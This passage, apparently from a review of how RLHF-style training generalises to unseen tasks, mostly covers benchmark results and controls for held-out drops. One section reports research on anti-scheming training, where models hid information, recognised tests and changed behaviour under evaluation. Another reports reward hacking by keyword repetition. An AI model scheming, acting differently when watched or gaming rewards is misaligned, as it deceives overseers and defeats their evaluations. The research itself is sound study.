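Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the summary test with newer models and more training methods. One of the methods, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also appears in most of the agent studies below. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the others in the group:

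$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely.

In this study, GRPO and PPO used a reward model trained on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, while DPO learned from those comparisons directly. The table shows how often a language-model judge preferred Llama-3.1-8B's output to the reference summary. None of these policies had trained on news summaries.

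| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 | – |
| Supervised | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 | 20.1 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 | 42.1 |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| Supervised, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 | 43.7 |

Judged by the gap between Reddit and news scores, PPO looks best and DPO worst, yet their win rates on news differ by less than two points. DPO's gap is large because it scores very high on Reddit, and it is only slightly larger than the gap before any training. PPO's gap is negative because its Reddit score dropped, which Karouzos and colleagues partly attribute to forgetting. On this test, DPO did as well as the alternatives on news and much better on Reddit, although Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO and similar methods as brittle under a change of domain.

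The results were quite different for a second model, OLMo-3-7B. Training on Reddit alone hardly changed its win rate on news, which was 39.1% at the start, 40.1% after DPO and 42.8% after GRPO. GRPO also had the larger gap this time. Adding news summaries to the supervised stage raised DPO's win rate on news to 66.9%, but news was then no longer an unseen task.

The gap can also be small when a policy has barely improved on the unseen task. When Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on answers to engineering questions and tested it on cooking questions, the gap was close to zero. But the DPO policy and the untrained model both won between 61% and 62% of comparisons on cooking, so training on engineering brought almost no gain there. The judge was also lenient. When the researchers told it to penalise answers that treated cooking as engineering, the DPO policy's win rate fell by almost four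 points. In a third test, they trained models to respond safely to requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence. With GRPO, the share of safe responses rose by only 5.5 points on cybercrime and 6.6 on violence. The low final score on violence is therefore due more to weak training than to poor transfer.

A policy's accuracy at ranking other models' answers is a poor substitute for testing the answers it writes itself. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) trained policies on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preferences. As DPO moved the policy further from its starting model, its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the starting model peaked and then fell. With GRPO and a learned reward, the reward and the win rate rose together over the range tested. The held-out pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, so ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge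 even without a new task.

In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal and Sasnauskas (2025) modified reward-based training and DPO to try to limit the drop in performance when prompts change. Their versions optimise for unfavourable changes in the mix of prompts instead of only for the average training prompt. After training on Unified-Feedback, these versions did better than the standard ones on two other datasets, with the clearest gains in reasoning.

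### Imitation or reinforcement learning

Researchers have also debated whether reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which supervised models memorised their training prompts and did worse on unfamiliar ones, while reinforcement learning improved performance on both. These studies mostly used programmed rewards, and their results depend on which supervised checkpoint the researchers chose.

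*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) shows that reinforcement learning can appear to help or harm performance on unseen tasks, depending on which supervised checkpoint it is compared with. The experiments used tasks with checkable answers, such as a card game that requires arithmetic. Performance outside the training distribution peaked partway through supervised training and then fell. Reinforcement learning from the final checkpoint recovered some or all of the loss but did not beat the peak. On CommonsenseQA, for example, a Llama model scored 81% at its best supervised checkpoint, 62% at the last one and 69% after reinforcement learning. Developers could find the best checkpoint only by testing on the held-out tasks, which would then no longer count as unseen.

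### New constraints on familiar requests

IFBench tests a modest kind of novelty by giving models ordinary requests with an unfamiliar constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduces 58 constraints that do not occur in the older IFEval benchmark, with a program to check each one. Many models, some with only 2 billion parameters, scored above 80% on IFEval, but leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench's 300 prompts.

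Pyatkin and colleagues interpret the difference as overfitting to IFEval's 25 constraint types. This is plausible, especially since *Tulu 3* found that practice on those types hardly helped with others. But they also chose constraints that were meant to be hard, so the difference in scores mixes novelty with difficulty. Their training experiments are better evidence. They wrote 29 more constraints for training, combined them with the IFEval ones and trained with GRPO. The reward came from the checking programs. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, they also tried adding a reward model trained on preferences:

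| Version | IFEval (seen constraints) | IFBench (unseen constraints) | AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5 |
| Programmed reward | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3 |
| Programmed and learned rewards | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6 |

The programmed reward produced a transfer gain of 19 points on unseen constraints, so the policy had learned more than how to satisfy the constraints in its training data. But general quality fell by 12 points. In one example, the policy answered a mathematics problem by repeating the required keywords over and over. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns the reward without doing what the user wanted. Adding the reward model restored most of the general quality but removed about three-quarters of the transfer gain.

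Policies transferred better when trained on prompts with up to five or six constraints than on prompts with up to three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. Training on a greater variety of constraints also helped, though the number of IFEval constraint types in the mixture mattered less for IFBench scores than for IFEval scores. Within a constraint type, training on numbers outside the test range (such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences instead of 1 to 20) gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values did as well as training on the test range, and often better.

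The choice of algorithm mattered much less on unseen constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts, using the checking programs to label DPO's preference pairs. GRPO scored 9 to 10 points higher than DPO on IFEval but only 1 to 3 points higher on IFBench, where each score has a standard error of about 2.6 points.

Policies trained from pre-trained models scored 47–54% on IFBench, compared with 45–46% for policies trained from models already fine-tuned as assistants, which did slightly better on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the higher IFBench scores to step-by-step reasoning, which their prompt format encouraged in the policies trained from pre-trained models. The two groups also had different training histories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

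A further change of format largely removed the benefit. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which models draft whole documents. The constraints usually apply to individual sections, and a language model judges whether each section contains the right content. Training on the 29 constraints written alongside IFBench barely improved scores on these documents and often led to reward hacking. Skill at new constraints of the same kind is therefore weak evidence of a general ability to follow instructions.

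### Agents in unseen environments

For agents, a new environment can change the goal, the available actions and the form of the observations at once. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used programmed rewards to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one of five environments at a time, then tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop (WebShop), question answering with a search engine (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI).

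Scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the training environment. In the other four environments, the average change ranged from −3 to +7 points, depending on the model and the training environment. Across the five choices of training environment, the 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it was trained and 3.4 points in the others.

These averages combine large gains and large losses. Of the 40 results in unseen environments, 28 are above the starting model's and 12 are below. Training the larger model on SearchQA raised its WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1, probably because both require good search queries. Training the same model on BabyAI instead lowered its WebShop score to 10.3. Xi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent coming to depend on the list of valid actions that BabyAI provides at every step. But the smaller model's WebShop score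 rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so the list can't fully explain the drop.

Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones, according to how well the untrained 7-billion-parameter model did on them. They then trained that model on one group and tested it on both. The last column of the table gives the average change on all of an environment's tasks after training in each of the other four:

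| Environment | Hard tasks, untrained | Hard tasks, after easy training | Hard tasks, after hard training | All tasks, after training elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | +3.9 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | −0.1 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | +4.2 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | −1.4 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | +10.6 |

Training on easy WebShop tasks raised the score on hard tasks by 60.1 points, 94% of the gain from training on the hard tasks themselves. The share was about as high on ALFWorld and BabyAI, but only 64% on SearchQA. An agent that trains on easy tasks learns the environment's commands and responses, which are the same for the hard ones. Changing the difficulty is a small shift compared with changing the environment, so good results on hard tasks are weak evidence of how well the agent will perform in a new environment.

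Training a model in several environments improved its performance in each of them, with little forgetting, but didn't reliably help in environments it hadn't trained in. The order of training also mattered. A model trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft, an unseen environment, than one trained in the opposite order.

### When practice in one environment harms another

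In a study led by researchers at Meta, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found losses where Xi and colleagues mostly found small gains. They distinguish in-domain tests, which use held-out tasks from an environment in which the policy trained, from cross-domain tests, which use environments from which the policy saw no tasks during reinforcement learning. They point out that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalises comes from in-domain tests.

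In one study, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on one of four environments (WebShop, ALFWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban or the simulated laboratory SciWorld), then tested it on the other three. The programmed reward gave 10 points for success and deducted 0.1 for an invalid action. They saved a checkpoint every 15 steps and averaged success over the last four, from steps 105 to 150. Averaging guards against a lucky checkpoint without using the cross-domain scores to choose one. They repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

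"Cross-domain" describes only the reinforcement learning stage. The untrained model almost never succeeded on WebShop or SciWorld, so the researchers prepared two starting policies. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The other had supervised training (mid-training) on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Sokoban was the only environment absent from both preparations. In the other environments, the cross-domain tests partly measure whether the policy retains a skill it had already practised.

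Success fell below the starting level in 16 of 18 cross-domain results. For example, training the first policy on ALFWorld reduced its success on WebShop from 34.4% to 15.2%. In Xi and colleagues' experiment with the same pair of environments, both models' WebShop scores rose. The starting policies may explain the difference, since Meta's had just learned to use WebShop and could lose that skill. The studies also used different model families and scoring rules, so this explanation is a guess.

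Liu and colleagues suspected that training in environments with longer descriptions and longer plans does less damage to other skills. This pattern came from only four environments, so they tested the effect of longer descriptions by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark about the colour of a wall, to the training observations in half of the attempts. Cross-domain success rose in 11 of 15 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in one. On average, it rose by about 2.8 percentage points. Only one of the 15 results was above the starting policy's level, so the added text mostly limited the damage. Another suggested distraction is a random WebShop page on a monitor in an ALFWorld room, but if developers train with it, WebShop is no longer an unseen environment.

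Mid-training made the policy lose less on WebShop but more on Sokoban, which its supervised data didn't cover. After reinforcement learning on Sokoban, the policy without mid-training dropped from 34.4% to 15.0% on WebShop, while the mid-trained one dropped only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The mid-trained policy's success on Sokoban fell from 14.1% to 9.8% after training on ALFWorld and to 9.0% after training on WebShop, whereas the other policy stayed slightly above its starting level of 12.5%. The evidence for a greater loss on uncovered tasks comes from Sokoban alone.

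Letting the policy reason in words before acting also helped preserve some skills. After training on ALFWorld, the first policy did slightly better there without reasoning (77.0% against 73.0%), so an in-domain test alone would have favoured that version. But its success rate on WebShop was only 0.8% without reasoning, compared with 15.2% with it.

### No valid plans in two new domains

The largest drop occurred in formal planning. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from ten planning domains, such as loading a ferry or stacking blocks. A planning problem lists the possible actions, the conditions for each, the starting state and the goal. The program VAL checks whether each step of a proposed plan is allowed and whether the plan reaches the goal.

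After supervised training, 82.9% of the model's plans for new problems in the ten training domains were valid. A version also trained with GRPO, using a programmed reward based on VAL's verdict, reached 78.1%. In Rover and Briefcase, two domains absent from training, neither version produced a valid plan for any of the 250 problems in each domain. If the true success rate in a domain were above 1.2%, the probability of 250 failures in a row would be below 5%.

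The score of zero on the new domains hides some partial skill, because a plan with one wrong step counts as a complete failure. The plans there had correct syntax and seldom broke the rules for an action, but they looped or wandered without reaching the goal. The training domains also varied in difficulty, from 100% validity in two of them to 16% in one about satellites, so the new domains may simply have been hard. A model this small may also have scored zero on them before fine-tuning, in which case training did not lower its score there. Belcamino and colleagues call the result strong evidence of a severe gap in their setting "rather than a definitive statement about all fine-tuning paradigms".

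A model can also score zero on a task that it has the ability to do. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) constructed such a case, starting with a model that behaved like a mixture of 20 policies, each of which answered a different three of six types of question. The model was then trained on three of the types by reinforcement learning with a programmed reward. The policy that answered exactly those three became dominant. Accuracy rose to about 60% on the trained types but fell to zero on the other three, which required the same skills. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can cause such a collapse, but not that it does so in ordinary models.

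### Training against covert behaviour

Developers also want safety training to carry over to situations it didn't include. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, studied this in two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters for the task. It uses covert actions as a measurable sign of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

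*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Balesni, Schoen and colleagues, 2025) tests deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to read and reason about written rules before it acts. The training combined imitation with reinforcement learning on artificial tasks in which rules conflicted. In this method, a language model that can see the rules usually grades the answers, so the reward is neither learned from comparisons nor a fixed program. Across 26 evaluations absent from this training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%.

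This is a large transfer gain, but the evaluations were all agentic scenarios, as one of the researchers explains in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, so they were fairly similar to the training tasks. The models had also been through OpenAI's usual alignment training before the experiment, so covert behaviour was not entirely new to them.

A larger problem is that the models often recognised the scenarios as tests. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) warns that this complicates the results. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...*, the researchers also found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models becoming better at spotting tests.

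A simple calculation shows how much this could hide. Suppose that the trained model recognises a share $w$ of the scenarios as tests and never acts covertly in those. Its rate in the remaining scenarios is then

$$\frac{0.4\%}{1-w}$$

If the model recognises 90% of the scenarios, the rate in the rest is 4%. For awareness to account for the whole reduction, the model would have to recognise about 97%, which would put the rate in the rest at the original 13%. But 13% may be too low a reference point, because the original models also recognised some tests. The calculation also assumes that the unrecognised scenarios resemble real use, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

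The improvement may not last, either. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* found that hidden goals could survive the training and that later training for other capabilities weakened its effect. A good result on held-out scenarios therefore applies to the checkpoint tested, and developers need to repeat the test after further training.

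## What a drop on held-out tasks indicates

In the made-up experiment, a fine-tuned policy succeeds 80% of the time on its 20 training tasks and 60% of the time on five held-out ones. Several faults can produce this 20-point gap, so it doesn't necessarily show how much worse the policy does because a task is new. Each fault needs a different fix. For example, a better reward model won't help if the grading program is rejecting the policy's correct answers.

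| Cause of the drop | Comparison that isolates it | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The held-out tasks are harder | Test the starting model on both sets, and train a reference policy on the held-out tasks | The starting model has a similar gap, or the reference policy also scores low |
| The policy memorised its training tasks | Test it on new instances of the seen tasks | Its score on the seen tasks falls too |
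| The reward model made errors | Retrain the policy with an independent score as the reward | Success on the held-out tasks rises |
| The grader is faulty on new tasks | Have people regrade a sample of attempts from both sets | People accept attempts that the grader rejected |
| The format or test setup is unfamiliar | Run the same policy on the same tasks in a familiar setup | Success rises, mainly on the held-out tasks |
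| The policy pursues the wrong goal | Build tasks in which the intended goal and the suspected one lead to different outcomes | The policy competently reaches the wrong outcome |

A drop can have several causes at once, so developers may need more than one comparison. Reading failed attempts helps them decide where to start. Xi and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5-mini, sort their agents' failures into eight types. On the shopping site WebShop, errors in which the agent lost track of its situation made up 4.3% of failures for agents trained there and 21.9% for agents trained elsewhere. That suggests a real difficulty with the new environment rather than a grading fault. On the question-answering task SearchQA, guessing or making up facts was about equally common in both groups (23.8% and 21.2%), so it can't explain why one group did worse than the other.

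Memorisation is the easiest cause to check. Suppose the 80% was measured on the instances the policy trained on, and the policy succeeds on only 72% of new instances of the same tasks. Eight points of the 20-point drop are then due to new instances rather than new tasks. But the new instances have to differ noticeably from the old ones, or the policy can still pass the test by repeating memorised movements, as happened on LIBERO.

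A faulty grader needs some arithmetic. If it rejects a share $f$ of true successes and accepts a share $g$ of true failures, a true success rate $p$ produces a measured rate $m$:

$$m = (1-f)\,p + g\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-g}{1-f-g}$$

Suppose people regrade a sample from the held-out tasks and find that $f$ is 15% and $g$ is 5%. The true rate behind the measured 60% is then 0.55/0.80, or about 69%. If the grader is accurate on the seen tasks, this correction removes nearly half the gap. To estimate both error rates, people have to regrade accepted attempts as well as rejected ones.

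### Two controls for difficulty

Suppose that before fine-tuning, the model succeeded 50% of the time on the seen tasks and 35% on the unseen ones.

| | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| Fine-tuned policy | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Gain | 30 points | 25 points | 5 points |

Fifteen points of the 20-point gap between training and held-out tasks existed before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning raised the policy's score by 30 points on the training tasks and 25 on the held-out tasks, so most of the improvement seems to have generalised.

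The second control is a reference policy that developers train on the held-out tasks, using the same method for the same length of time, and then test on new instances of those tasks. If it reaches 70%, training on the held-out tasks recovers 10 points of the gap and leaves the other 10.

The first control leaves 5 points for imperfect transfer and the second leaves 10. They differ because the starting model shows how hard the tasks are before any training on them, and the reference policy shows how hard they are afterwards. Subtracting the initial gap assumes that both sets would gain equally from training, but here the seen tasks gained 30 points and the unseen tasks would have gained 35, which accounts for the 5-point difference between the controls. A task can be hard at first but easy to learn, for instance if it depends on one unfamiliar command.

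Percentage points are also a questionable unit. A policy at 50% can gain 30 points, but one at 90% cannot, so equal gains in points may not reflect equal learning. One alternative is the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, the gains are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Seen:}\quad & \log\tfrac{0.80}{0.20} - \log\tfrac{0.50}{0.50} = 1.39\\
\text{Unseen:}\quad & \log\tfrac{0.60}{0.40} - \log\tfrac{0.35}{0.65} = 1.02
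\end{aligned}$$

The gain on unseen tasks was 0.83 times the gain on seen tasks in percentage points (25/30) and 0.74 times in log-odds. If the two gains had been equal, the unseen tasks would have reached 65% on the points scale or 68% on the log-odds scale. Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim that holds on only one of them is weak. The comparison with the reference policy depends less on the scale, because both policies start from the same 35%. The fine-tuned policy made 71% of the reference policy's gain in points and 70% in log-odds.

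The two controls can differ far more in real experiments. Xi and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model started at 28.6 on WebShop and 31.2 on SearchQA. After training on WebShop, it scored 86.5 there and 33.3 on SearchQA. The starting model did slightly better on SearchQA, so by the first control, the whole 53-point gap is due to fine-tuning. But a model trained directly on SearchQA reached only 46.1, so direct training would have closed just 13 points of the gap. The controls differ because direct training improved SearchQA scores much less than WebShop scores.

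### Swapping the seen and unseen tasks

Developers can also train a second policy on the held-out tasks and test it on the original training tasks. If $T$ is the average loss from not practising a set of tasks and $D$ is the difference in difficulty between the sets, the two gaps are

$$G_1 = T + D, \qquad G_2 = T - D$$

Their average is $T$, and half their difference is $D$. Difficulty cancels out because each policy serves as the reference policy for the other.

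This calculation is possible with Xi and colleagues' results because they trained on each environment separately and also on easy and hard tasks within each environment. The figures below are for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| First set / second set | Gap when trained on the first | Gap when trained on the second | Loss from lack of practice ($T$) | Difference in difficulty ($D$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
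| WebShop: easy / hard | 10.6 | −6.5 | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| SearchQA: easy / hard | 64.7 | −66.3 | −0.8 | 65.5 |
| WebShop / SearchQA | 53.2 | −1.0 | 26.1 | 27.1 |

On average, lack of practice accounts for none of the largest gap in the table, the 64.7 points between easy and hard SearchQA tasks. It accounts for about half of the smaller gap between the two environments.

An average can hide differences between the two directions. On SearchQA, the model trained on hard tasks outperformed the model trained on easy tasks by 7.5 points on the easy tasks and 5.9 points on the hard ones. The first difference counts as a gain on held-out tasks and the second as a drop, so they nearly cancel. The hard tasks were better training material, but the calculation has no separate term for that.

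The made-up experiment isn't suited to a swap, because a policy trained on five tasks would have seen much less variety than one trained on 20. Developers who plan to use this control need two sets of tasks of similar size and breadth.

### Replacing the reward model

Neither control for difficulty shows whether the reward model caused part of the drop. To find out, developers can retrain the policy on the same 20 tasks with the independent score as its reward. Suppose this policy reaches 84% on the seen tasks and 70% on the unseen ones. Training on the reward model then lowered the score by 4 points on the seen tasks and 10 on the unseen ones, which widened the gap from 14 points to 20. If the score on the unseen tasks had stayed at 60%, the reward model would be an unlikely cause.

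In cases 2 and 4, the policy never trains on the held-out tasks, so the reward model never scores attempts at them during training. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is therefore only indirect evidence about this cause. The damage comes from habits it rewarded on the training tasks, such as writing long answers.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A policy can learn more slowly from a program that reports only success or failure than from a learned reward, as in Liang and colleagues' robot simulations, so it may not have finished learning after the same number of training steps. Developers can address this by training both policies until their scores on development tasks level off. The program may also check only part of what users want, as in the IFBench experiments.

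The reference policy's score also depends on the reward used to train it. If that reward comes from a reward model trained without comparisons from the held-out tasks, a low score may be due to bad rewards rather than hard tasks. If the reference policy trains on the independent score but the original policy trained on the reward model, the 10 recoverable points include the effects of both lack of practice and reward error. Training one reference policy on each reward separates these effects.

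### A capable policy with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail in a new environment. In a capability failure, the agent does nothing sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but appears to pursue a reward other than the one it was trained on.

The best-known experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" used CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. A program computed the reward correctly, so reward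 error can't explain the result. "Get the coin" and "move right" had earned the same reward in training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

The researchers measured the two kinds of failure separately: how often the agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels, and how often it reached the end without the coin when coins were placed at random. An agent that ignores coins will still bump into some, so they also calculated how often the agent would have touched an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline implies, so coins had some influence on its behaviour. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation.

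How much variety an agent needs depends on the environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and tried letting the cheese appear in a wider region around that corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

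Whether a result counts as misgeneralisation can depend on what the developers intended. In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If the developers wanted lines, the agent had learned the wrong goal, but its training did not establish whether shape or colour mattered.

The formal definition compares two explanations of a sequence of actions $\tau$. One is an agent pursuing some reward $R$, and the other is an unoptimised device $d$ that follows a fixed pattern of behaviour:

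$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the probability assigned to each reward or device beforehand. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its true reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agent}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{device}}$. Langosco and colleagues calculated both sums in a small grid world. For a language model or a real robot, there are far too many possible rewards and devices to sum over, so developers have to rely on targeted tests.

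In the made-up experiment, developers can start by checking what the policy did in the 40% of held-out attempts that failed. If it often put the red cup neatly on the shelf when the instruction said "drawer", they can vary the two destinations and see which one it follows. More than one wrong goal may explain the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that "move right" was the better description. A failure also counts as pursuing a wrong goal only if the policy still acts competently after the task changes. The robot arms in LIBERO-PRO followed almost the same path after researchers removed the target object, which looks more like repeating a memorised movement than competently pursuing another goal.

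When a policy trained on a learned reward pursues the wrong goal, the error may come from the reward model or from the policy. To find out which, developers can have the reward model score failed and successful attempts at the same held-out task. If the failures score higher, the reward model is also wrong. If the successes score higher, the policy probably learned the wrong goal from adequate rewards, as in CoinRun.

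### The test setup: ARC-AGI-3

A policy can also fail because of the software around it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, so an agent has to explore to learn the rules and the goal. Human testers could solve every environment, so impossible tasks cannot explain a low score.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of connecting a model to the games. The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize's results table. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model achieved this score with the adapter and scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The model and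 the benchmark were the same, so the setup accounts for the difference of almost 30 points.

The effect can be even larger. With GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, ARC Prize varied how much reasoning the model did before each move. At the highest level, the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. At the low level, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter, but a developer who had only the standard results would conclude that the model needs a lot of reasoning to cope with new games.

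OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* partly attributes the low score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to a test format unlike the one in training. The test setup discarded the model's reasoning after each step and cut off the oldest part of long conversations. In training and in OpenAI's products, the model keeps its reasoning, and the software summarises conversations that grow too long.

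The setup can also change how models rank. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. In ARC Prize's table, which appears to list each model's best result, it scores 97.7%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. ARC Prize now publishes results from both the standard setup and the adapter. The standard results are better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter results better show what a model can do in the software its developer built for it.

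The setup around a model can also be fitted to familiar tasks. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known environment with hand-built supporting software, then 0% on an unfamiliar one. The software's developers had, in effect, built their own knowledge of the first environment into it. A high held-out score is evidence of generalisation only if developers built the setup without using the held-out tasks.

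Developers who suspect that the setup caused the drop on held-out tasks need to change it for the seen tasks too. If a better setup raises the held-out score from 60% to 70% and the seen score from 80% to 90%, the policy performs better on both, but the gap is still 20 points, so the original setup didn't cause it. Xi and colleagues could test their explanation for the BabyAI-trained agent's poor WebShop score this way, by adding a list of valid actions to WebShop.

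### Comparing many models on both sets

So far, the controls have needed extra training or testing of one policy. If many policies are already available, developers can test all of them on both sets and see whether one drop is unusual. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, did this on a large scale for image models, with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy on a familiar test set against its accuracy on a shifted one, such as satellite photographs from later years. The points usually lay close to a line of the form

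$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{unseen accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{seen accuracy}) + b$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$, called the probit, turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Like the log-odds, it stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On one remake of the CIFAR-10 image test, the line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models. Larger models, longer training and more data from the same source moved models only along the line.

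Such a line gives the expected drop for each level of skill. Suppose the results of other policies suggest that one scoring 80% on the seen tasks should score 67% on the unseen ones. The policy in the made-up experiment scored 60% on the unseen tasks, 7 points below that prediction, and the other 13 points of its drop are normal for these test sets. Harder tasks could explain those 13 points, but so could a faulty grader or an awkward format that affects every policy equally. Either fault would shift the whole line, so comparing policies wouldn't reveal it.

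The pattern also has exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on hospitals seen in training ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove the spread. On photographs of wild animals, models pre-trained on other images followed a different line from those trained from scratch, so comparing the two groups on one line would be misleading.

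*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that the relationship can reverse in image models trained on data with both wrong labels and misleading features, such as a colour that usually indicated the right digit. When few labels were wrong, models that did better on familiar data also did better on new data, but when many were wrong, they did worse on new data. On satellite images, the usual relationship returned when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. Preference data also combine noisy labels with misleading features, such as length, so a reversal in reward models is plausible, but the paper didn't test any.

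It is also unclear whether a good result on one unseen test predicts a good result on another. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned two families of language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested checkpoints on seven other datasets. Better models tend to do better everywhere, so the researchers first removed the part of each result that familiar accuracy could predict. If $s_t^d$ is the accuracy of checkpoint $t$ on dataset $d$, and $f^d$ predicts it from the familiar accuracy $s_t^{\text{seen}}$, the remainder is

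$$e_t^d = s_t^d - f^d\big(s_t^{\text{seen}}\big)$$

They then correlated the remainders for each pair of unseen datasets and found no overall pattern. A checkpoint that did unexpectedly well on one dataset might do unexpectedly well or badly on another, and the same pair could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another.

The conclusion can therefore depend on which dataset is held out. One 30-billion-parameter model scored 96.1% on its training dataset, 86.0% on a second dataset and 49.7%, about the level of guessing, on a third. Testing it on only one held-out dataset would have shown a drop of either 10 or 46 points. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also found that checkpoints which generalise well on one dataset often don't on another, although the correlation was higher in larger models. Both studies compared checkpoints and didn't involve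 policies trained on rewards, but their findings are a good reason to publish the result for each held-out task.

### What a theoretical bound adds

Theorists have tried to limit the drop in advance. In the best-known result, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error of a classifier $h$ on a new distribution $N$ after training on a source distribution $S$:

$$\varepsilon_N(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + d(S,N) + \lambda$$

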